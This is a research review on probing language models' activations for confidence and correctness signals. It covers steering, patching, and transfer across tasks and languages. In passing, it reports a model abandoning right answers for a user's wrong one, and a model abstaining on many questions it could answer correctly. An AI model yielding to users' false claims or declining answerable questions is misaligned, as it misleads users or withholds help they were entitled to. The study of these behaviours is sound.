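Some of these features may be false positives. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features and acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of tests. If they had tested 10,000 features with no real link to error, about 250 would have passed a two-sided test at the 5% level in the required direction, close to the 255 they found. But chance alone is unlikely to explain this result, because the median split linked most of the 255 features to uncertainty as well as error. These features may carry a weak version of the same mixed signal.

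Suppressing features can't rule out a separate error mechanism either. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the ones that affect it most. When they removed single features, a linear probe predicted the direction of the resulting change correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases. An estimate based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation, was correct in 91% to 97%. Patel and colleagues selected features by differences in activation, so they could have chosen features that have no effect and missed others that influence errors.

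The signal may also be spread across too many features for any single one to capture. In GPT-2 Small, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found 307 features out of 24,576 that correlated with correctness after a strict correction for multiple tests. No single feature explained as much as 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained at least 35%. In a model like that, researchers would have to change many features together to test whether answering and confidence can be altered separately.

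## Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe can't show that the model uses the signal, because the model's later components respond only to some directions in the residual stream, and a probe can find a signal that none of them responds to. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could predict the model's stated confidence from activations at several token positions after an answer, but changing the activations at some of those positions had no effect on the stated confidence.

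Researchers test this claim mainly by steering and patching. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds αv to the hidden state h, where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the push. If the model then refuses more questions or reports less confidence, moving h along v affects that behaviour. The choice of v matters because the push changes a probe's score, w · h + b, by α(w · v). Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Steering along w raises the score by 5, steering along (1, 0) raises it by 3, and steering along (0.8, −0.6) leaves it unchanged. A behaviour that responds to steering along (0.8, −0.6) may therefore be unrelated to what the probe measures.

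Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, as Teplica and colleagues did in their causal tracing. It usually copies the whole vector at a position, so it can show that the position matters but not which part of the vector is responsible. Patching and steering both need controls, because any large disturbance can change a model's output. For steering, the obvious control is a random direction of the same length.

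### Steering along the probe's own direction

*The Confidence Manifold* reports the most direct test. Its probes were logistic regressions that separated right from wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The experiment added a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, at every token while the model answered questions that were not used to train the probe.

Without steering, Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 56% of 617 questions wrongly. Steering along the probe's direction raised the error rate to 61% at α = −5 and lowered it to 52% at α = +5, a range of 9.1 points before rounding. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by only 0.8 points, and along a direction perpendicular to the probe's by 0.3. Across six models, steering along the probe's direction changed the error rate by 2.8 to 10.0 points.

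This is good evidence that the models' answers depend on the direction the probe found. But the effect is small, and it concerns which answers the models give, not whether they hedge or decline to answer when uncertain. The probe's training questions also came from TruthfulQA, where the right answer often contradicts a popular belief, so the direction may partly encode a tendency to contradict popular beliefs.

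The paper's second test was concept erasure, which removes the part of each activation that lies along a direction. For a direction w of length 1, the result is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

After erasure, the AUROC for detecting correct answers fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary, but only for detection. The test shows that erasure removed the information from the activations, but not whether the model depends on that information to answer. To find that out, researchers would have to erase the direction while the model answers and count its errors or refusals.

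A third method looked for the smallest set of directions that, when swapped between right and wrong answers, could flip an example's predicted correctness. It worked best with one to five directions. This result also concerns predicted correctness, so it adds little to the evidence from steering.

### Recognising a name

A model might decline a question simply because it doesn't recognise the person or thing in it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that track recognition. They found some that were active when the model could recall facts about an athlete, film or other entity, and others that were active when it could not.

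Steering with the unknown-entity features made the model refuse questions about known entities, and steering with the known-entity features made it invent facts about entities it otherwise declined to discuss. Ferrando and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen features for comparison. They did not manipulate the weights of a confidence probe, so their results are only indirect evidence about such probes.

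Anthropic's 2025 report *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that would explain this behaviour. Features that promote refusal are active by default, and known-entity features suppress them. The model can invent an answer when a familiar name suppresses the refusal but the model lacks the fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

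These findings support the claim that the model uses a familiarity signal. It is less clear whether the features also represent confidence in a particular fact. The Karpathy example can't settle this, because the model may strongly but falsely associate Karpathy with that paper. The answer is clearer when the prompt gives the name first. A model processes text from left to right, so in "Andrej Karpathy was born in", its activations at the name are the same whatever comes next. A feature at that position therefore can't reflect confidence about the birthplace in particular. If the model has such confidence, it must form at a later token.

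The same circuit could explain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe gave its lowest scores to questions that models answered with "I don't know". An unfamiliar name would both lower the score and trigger the refusal.

### Deciding whether to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines abstention on multiple-choice questions. The study gave each model 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten to have four options, in two rounds. The first round measured the model's confidence in its chosen option. The second added a fifth option, abstaining.

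GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its first-round confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. The fit was still weak, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.11.

The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B. For each question, the team calculated a margin:

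margin = probability of the best answer option − probability of abstaining

The steering direction was the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions with large margins and on 25 with small ones, all answered correctly. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

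The effect is large, but its meaning is uncertain. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, the fifth option, so the direction could just as well encode a preference for that option as doubt about the answer. The team attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answer options. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was most probable. A shift in those probabilities is almost the same thing as a change in abstention, and can't explain it. The main experiment also compared steering only with no steering, not with steering along a random direction.

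The direction was not that of a correctness probe, and Gemma's activations seem to have held little extra information about correctness. Probes at the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any information about correctness beyond the model's output confidence and stated confidence predicted abstention no better than chance. Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than output confidence did.

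In another experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o did not follow the rule closely. A statistical fit to its choices implies that, when 80% confident, GPT-4o would abstain half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although the instruction in that case was to answer. The team left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that were already willing to abstain.

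### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at different layers to trace the signal they had found at the line break after an answer. They steered along the difference between the model's average activations for 25 correct answers it rated "Almost certain" and for 25 correct answers it rated "No chance".

Steering had its largest effect in layers 21 to 25 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model states its confidence. The model therefore seems to assess the answer at the line break and pass the result on. It would make this assessment before reading the request for a confidence rating, which comes after the line break.

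Patching supported this account. When the team replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, the model's stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the next token recovered none.

The strongest evidence comes from swapping line-break activations between questions. Inserting an activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised stated confidence. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had a smaller effect, so general disruption can't be the whole explanation. This control is valuable because the team reported a steering control at other token positions but none with random directions. The experiments manipulated a stated-confidence direction or whole activations,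 not the weights of a correctness probe.

The team argues that its interventions kept activations within their normal range, but this is true only of the weaker steering. With the stronger steering, the cosine similarity between altered and original activations at the line break was 0.992 to 0.994, below the 0.998 to 1.000 normally found between different questions. The results with weaker steering are therefore more convincing.

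#### More than token probability

A model's stated confidence could simply reflect the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. To check, Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average and their minimum. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained another 38%.

The activations carry information beyond token probability, but that information doesn't make stated confidence more accurate. Average token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Some of the extra information may reflect familiarity with the answer or a general tendency to accept it, as Lu's work on endorsement would suggest.

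### Catching its own errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests whether the signal at the line break also affects what a model does about a wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, judged each of its answers correct or incorrect, and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

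The study measures error detection by d′, a standard measure of how well two groups are told apart:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. The rounded shares of 98% and 68% give a d′ of about 1.6, and the study reports 1.67.

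The patching experiment used 1,000 questions, on which d′ was 1.17. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ to 0.09. The table shows the highest d′ after restoring the original activation at a single position.

| Position restored | Layer | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Token after the line break | any | no recovery |
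| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the activation at the line break recovered 74% of the lost ability, while restoring the one at the next token had no effect, although probes could predict the model's judgement from it. However, replacing the line break's activation with an average had almost no effect unless the team did the same to the last token of the answer, so the two positions seem to carry much of the same information.

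The experiment is weaker evidence about confidence than the swaps between questions because it restored whole activations. The restored activation at a line break may carry information about what the answer was, and later layers could then compute confidence from that information. The experiment used other token positions as controls and did not isolate a probe's direction.

#### Controls for surface text

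Probes at the line break predicted whether Gemma would accept an answer. Among wrong answers, where prediction is hardest, the probes' AUROC was 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis. The best combination of stated confidence and other output measures scored 0.72.

To check whether the probes were relying on the text, the team trained a classifier on the lengths of the question and answer and the common words in them. It predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC of only 0.56. This rules out simple cues from words and length, but the classifier could not detect an obscure subject or an implausible answer. The probes still helped predict whether the model would change its answer after the team accounted for P(IK), so question difficulty can't explain the whole signal.

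The study also claims that the line break indicates which errors the model can correct. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 whether the new answer would be right. The surface-text classifier scored 0.59 at predicting whether second answers were right, so the probe's result adds little support for the claim on Gemma's own trivia answers. The evidence is stronger for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe scored 0.77 and the output measures scored 0.57.

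### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that models' internal estimates of their accuracy are not closely related to the confidence they state. They should be if models used an accurate internal estimate when stating their confidence. The study gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that asked only for a confidence rating. Using the activations at the end of each prompt, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict the model's accuracy over 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence.

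Both probes worked well on Qwen2.5 7B, with R² values of up to 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. But the cosine similarity between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

Perpendicular weights are weak evidence on their own, because two probes can have perpendicular weights and still give similar scores. The correlation between their scores is

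correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ records how the entries of the activations vary together. Suppose the activations have two entries of equal variance with a correlation of 0.9. A probe that reads only the first entry and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The two probes also came from different prompts, which could make their weights differ for reasons unrelated to confidence. The same caution applies to a cosine of 0.007 that *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports between its probes for error detection and for P(IK).

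Miao and Ungar partly answer this objection in an appendix. They found several directions for each quantity in a shared set of activations and looked for the combinations that correlated most strongly. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and the maximum in most layers was between 0.23 and 0.36. This is better evidence that the two signals are only weakly related, though they are not independent.

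The relationship also depended on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions as differences of means, their cosine similarity reached 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this reversal to the reasoning process. But that prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything. The instruction to solve the problem may therefore have changed the activations, but the written solution could not have.

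#### Changing what the model says

Miao and Ungar steered along the stated-confidence direction rather than the accuracy probe's direction. The table shows the average confidence (in percent) that three models stated on TriviaQA questions.

| Model | α = −0.75 | No steering | α = +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.5 | 56.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 48.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5 | 60.6 | 67.8 |

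The direction affects the models' output. The two researchers obtained it by comparing high and low ratings of the same question under eleven prompts, most of which told the model how cautious or confident to be. Because the instruction varied while the question stayed the same, the direction may encode the instruction to be cautious more than actual uncertainty. The researchers reported no control with random directions.

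The researchers then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the model on each question, so that its stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method is useful, but the researchers' program, rather than the models, linked the accuracy signal to the stated confidence. The large improvement suggests that the models made poor use of the signal on their own.

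These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a model's stated confidence can depend on an internal assessment even if that assessment tracks accuracy poorly. The timing also differs, since Miao and Ungar measured confidence before the model answered, whereas the assessment at the line break reflects the answer.

### Signals that diverge in conversation

Measures of confidence that agree on a single question can diverge as a conversation continues. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four measures after a user replied to a model's answer: stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens, P(True), and a linear probe. Tran trained the probe on first answers and kept its weights fixed for the rest of the conversation. The user asked the model to answer again, agreed with it, or told it that it was wrong, sometimes giving another answer.

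For Qwen2.5 7B, the measures changed differently after the same replies. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved, while token probability often rose. P(True) barely changed unless the user proposed a plausible wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 on average when the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one.

The probe's score rose when the model corrected an error and fell when it abandoned a right answer, as a measure of correctness should. But when the model was asked to answer again and repeated a wrong answer, the score also rose, for 79 of 80 distinct questions. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true. Persistence fits poorly with the rise in score when the model corrected an error. Commitment to the current answer fits both cases better, and would resemble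 the endorsement that Lu found.

The result held up on new questions for Qwen2.5 7B. The results for Llama 3 8B also supported it after Tran trimmed the model's answers, but it did not hold up for four other models. Tran did no steering, so the study shows which measures change together but not whether any of them affects the answers.

The model's behaviour suggests that it had some signal of uncertainty but made limited use of it. Qwen2.5 7B repeated 81 wrong answers when asked a second time. Asking again after that corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

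## Whether the signal carries over to tasks other than recall

A model recalls a country's capital but has to compute the solution to an equation. If its activations hold a general estimate of its chance of being right, a probe should read that estimate in both cases. A probe that only detects how familiar a name is should do badly on the equation, which contains no names. Tests on other tasks can therefore help show what the signal is, as well as how useful it is.

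Researchers can test for a confidence signal on a new task in two ways. They can apply a probe trained on recall questions, or they can train a new probe on the task itself. The new probe may succeed where the old one fails, because the model may represent its chance of success along a different direction for each task. If the new probe succeeds, the activations predict correctness on that task, but not necessarily through the same signal as in recall.

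In earlier work, probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on negated versions of the same statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that new neural-network probes trained on negated statements did about as well as probes for the original statements. The activations still separated true negated statements from false ones, but in a way the earlier probes had not learned.

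### Applying a trained probe to a new task

Orgad and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of ten datasets and tested each probe on the other nine. Besides trivia and film roles, the datasets covered mathematics word problems, the sentiment of film reviews, and sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. For Mistral 7B Instruct, most pairings of training and test datasets scored above 0.5.

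That result means little, because the team reported whichever was larger, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.35 therefore becomes 0.65, and no reported value can be below 0.5. The team did this to catch signals that reverse between datasets, but a user would need labelled examples from the new task to know whether to reverse the scores.

A more informative test compares the probes with a score from the model's output, the lowest logit (the raw number behind a token's probability) among the tokens of the exact answer. Probes trained on other datasets rarely beat this score. Most exceptions were probes transferred among the recall datasets TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, or among three datasets that test common sense. On the common-sense datasets, the output score was close to chance (0.48 to 0.54), so it was easy to beat. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals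 of truthfulness, each tied to a skill.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar grouping with seven datasets, mainly using Qwen2.5 7B. Probes trained on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) worked on one another's questions. Probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer well to or from the other groups. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction similarly performed near chance on GSM8K.

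The team also trained probes on six datasets at a time and used them to approve or reject answers from the seventh. With the ordinary cut-off, the probes approved 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones on average. In a fifth of the tests, they approved at least 69% of the wrong answers. With a more cautious way of setting the cut-off, they approved only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

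Linear probes do better on a task when their training data include it. A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the seven specialised probes. This is encouraging for practical use, but it doesn't show that the tasks share a signal. Adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well, which suggests that the single probe was several task-specific probes in one.

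Successful transfer also has more than one explanation. In Lu's tests of transfer between mathematics and film questions, the direction that carried over tracked the model's endorsement of its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

#### What the angle between two probes can show

Azizian and colleagues say the probes failed to transfer because their weights point in different directions for different tasks. The cosine similarity between the probes' weights was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes with more similar weights transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. However, a correlation of that size leaves about 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained.

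Armstrong and colleagues found even lower cosine similarities, between −0.15 and 0.15, among their directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The directions were partly aligned in Gemma 2 2B, however.

Low cosine similarity between two probes is weaker evidence of separate signals than it looks. As with Miao and Ungar's probes, probes with perpendicular weights can still give similar scores, and noise in the fitted weights also lowers the similarity. If two probes for the same task each consisted of the true direction plus independent random noise of the same length, their cosine similarity in a space with thousands of dimensions would be about 0.5, even though both estimate the same direction. The natural baseline is the similarity between two probes fitted to separate halves of one dataset.

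### Changing the wording

A probe that measures a model's knowledge should stay accurate when a statement's wording changes but its meaning does not. Haller and colleagues tested ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on true and false statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish. Because they trained and tested new probes on the altered text for each change, their results concern what the activations contain, not whether a probe trained on the original text still works.

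On simple statements in their original form, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as the model gave the words lower probabilities. Translation lowered the score more than these probabilities would predict. The decline was just as steep on exam questions that the model normally answered correctly.

The rate of decline ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B on the paper's scale. The exact rates are doubtful because the paper gives both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and dataset.

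Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. But a working uncertainty signal could produce the same result, since a model should be unsure about a person when typos make the name unrecognisable. The model's own true-or-false judgements also got worse, and faster than the probes did. To test a confidence probe, researchers would have to compare its scores with the model's accuracy on the reworded questions.

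### Training a new probe on computed answers

Newly trained probes often predict success well when the model has to compute the answer. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on math word problems as well as trivia, and the table gives the range of AUROCs across their four models.

| Questions | Probe at end of question | Probe at end of exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.77 | 0.82–0.85 |
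| Mathematics | 0.72–0.83 | 0.92–0.96 |

Probing at the answer rather than before it improved results by 13 to 23 points in mathematics and by 6 to 10 in trivia. The larger gain in mathematics makes sense if much of what determines success there happens while the model works through the problem. Probes at the answer also beat the best score from the model's output by 6 to 18 points. Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own activations in mathematics, but they read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had begun working on the problem.

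#### Probing a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working at length, and they often reach an answer and then check it or try another method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split this working into pieces that each ended in an answer. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong, and the team trained probes on the last layer's activation at the end of each piece. They considered small neural networks as well as linear probes, but the best probe was often linear.

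The table gives AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets. The logic probe also ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but the mathematics probes did poorly on logic, where even a probe trained on logic reached only 0.67. Calibration transferred less well. On AIME, the transferred probes had a calibration error of 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. The AIME results come from only 30 test problems.

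#### Doubt, or an answer already reached

These probes may be detecting agreement between answers rather than doubt. The model produced about six answers per MATH problem, many of them while checking earlier ones. When a second method gives the same result as the first, the activations may register that agreement. Agreement is a good sign that an answer is right, so a probe could use it to predict correctness without reading any estimate of the model's chances.

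Zhang and colleagues also trained probes at earlier points in each piece of MATH working. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway, 74% just before the end and 79% at the answer. We would expect the late rise if the probe were detecting a result that the model had just worked out. The earlier figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of the model's answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have been roughly 77% accurate.

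The team then used the probe to stop the model at its first answer with a score above 0.9, which kept accuracy at 88.6% and used 19% fewer tokens. The model had evidently kept working after reaching a good answer. The saving is useful whether the probe measures confidence or only recognises a finished solution.

Reading the activations at the start of the reasoning avoids the problem of finished answers. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-8B on 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the final answer would be right. David interprets this as early self-assessment by the model.

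Difficulty can explain much of that score. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. When David looked at each group separately, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. Those scores are well above chance, but difficulty may explain part of them too, because it also varies within each group.

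David also allowed only 512 tokens per response, which is short for a reasoning model, and 566 responses reached the limit. About 620 answers were wrong in total, so cut-off responses may account for most of the errors. The probe could then have been predicting how much work a problem would take. The AUROC stayed above 0.84 in an analysis of long responses, but many of those were presumably cut off too.

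### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty as Gekhman and colleagues did for recall, by comparing answers to the same problem. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in nine of ten attempts and a hard problem right in one of ten. A probe that detects only which problem is easier gives the same score to every attempt at a given problem. With all 20 attempts pooled, its AUROC is

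0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

Within each problem, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most reports of successful probes on reasoning don't control for difficulty in this or any other way.

But the comparison also removes legitimate uncertainty. A model might accurately represent that a problem is too hard for it, and that signal would be the same on every attempt. A probe that reads only the question must score 0.5 on this test, because its input doesn't change between attempts. The test can therefore show whether a probe can judge a particular answer, but not whether the model can estimate its chances before it starts.

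In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) applied the test to computer code. They studied six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in and revising a partly blank text. They counted an attempt as right if the program passed its tests, and kept only problems with both passing and failing attempts. In the more detailed experiments, they also subtracted each problem's average activation, which removes anything its attempts have in common.

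The best AUROC within problems ranged from about 0.67 to 0.81 across the six models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best layer using the same scores. The result still held when passing and failing programs looked almost the same. When the team made tiny changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", a probe for the model DiffuCoder separated passing from failing versions with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks. Problem difficulty can't produce these results, so the activations must carry some information about the particular program.

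The probes were not clearly better than measures computed from the output. For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a measure based on the output's entropy scored 0.838, but this test used only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right like most language models, the probe scored 0.677 and the probability of the program scored 0.703.

Steering gave no improvement either. DiffuCoder solved 43.3% of problems normally, 38.8% when the team pushed its activations towards the "passing" direction, and 29.8% when they pushed the other way. Pushing in random directions barely changed the rate, at 42.9%. The direction evidently affects the model's output, but moving along it doesn't repair a program. Miglani and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because different bugs need different fixes, and a general verdict of "wrong" doesn't specify which one.

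### From one language to another

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) kept the task the same but changed the language. A linear probe was trained on a model's answers to factual questions in French, then applied to the model's answers in five other languages. Its input was a weighted average of all layers at the last token of the answer. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of human-translated search questions.

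| Test language | AUROC of the French probe | Difference from a probe trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| Russian | 0.80 | +0.01 |
| Polish | 0.73 | −0.09 |
| English | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | −0.23 |

The probe performed almost as well in Spanish and Russian as in French, so it can't have depended on French words. Kyriakou and colleagues report that transfer generally weakens as languages become less related. The results in this table follow that pattern less closely, since Russian did much better than English despite its different alphabet. On a second set of questions, adapted from MMLU, the drop in Japanese was only 0.07.

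Removing the middle layers hurt the probe most, which fits other evidence that models represent meaning similarly across languages in those layers. But the probe could be detecting familiarity or difficulty instead of confidence. Such a probe would also transfer between languages, because a famous composer is famous in both Spanish and French, and a hard question usually stays hard in translation.

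On MKQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens was also competitive with the probe, with an AUROC of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese, and it required no training. The probe had a clearer advantage in calibration. In Spanish, its calibration error was 0.20, compared with 0.61 for the token probabilities, although rescaling the probabilities could reduce their error.

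The two studies used different labels, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the damage that translation did in Haller and colleagues' experiments. Kyriakou and colleagues labelled the model's own answers in each language. If a model knows a fact in English but not in Japanese, its Japanese answer will probably be wrong, and a low score for that answer is correct. A probe for the truth of a statement is wrong if it gives a true statement a low score in Japanese, even if the model doesn't know the fact in that language.

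### From short answers to long text

A long response can contain dozens of facts, some right and some invented, so a single score for the whole response is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, which Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, labelled as supported or not. An entity's score was the highest of its tokens' scores. Using the highest score suits a phrase such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

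On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Probes trained on long text also worked well on short answers, but probes trained on short answers did much worse on long text. A probe's success on trivia questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a biography or a legal summary.

The probes also flagged wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on labels about entities. This is some of the better evidence that the signal extends beyond recall. As with reasoning models, though, a score pooled across mathematics problems doesn't separate low confidence in an answer from the difficulty of the problem.

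The labels may favour familiar entities, because Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as invented if the search found too little information to decide. A real but obscure person could therefore be labelled as invented, which would teach the probe to treat obscurity as error. In a check with errors inserted into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities that the team had not changed.

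A probe trained on one model could detect invented entities in text written by another, which also makes it less likely that the probes measure a model's private uncertainty. Here the activations come from the model reading the text, so they can't contain the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. They may reflect the reading model's own knowledge or how plausible the text is. Obeso and colleagues likewise infer that the probes capture general patterns of invention more than signals specific to one model.

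### Larger and stronger models

None of these experiments probed a model close to today's strongest. Most of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest have roughly 100 billion. Probing requires access to activations, which outside researchers can rarely get for closed models, so measurements of the strongest models depend largely on the companies that build them.

The trends with model size are mixed, so they don't support a simple extrapolation either. Zhang and colleagues found that probes generally worked better on larger reasoning models. But in Haller and colleagues' tests, the largest model's separation of true from false statements deteriorated fastest as the statements were reworded.
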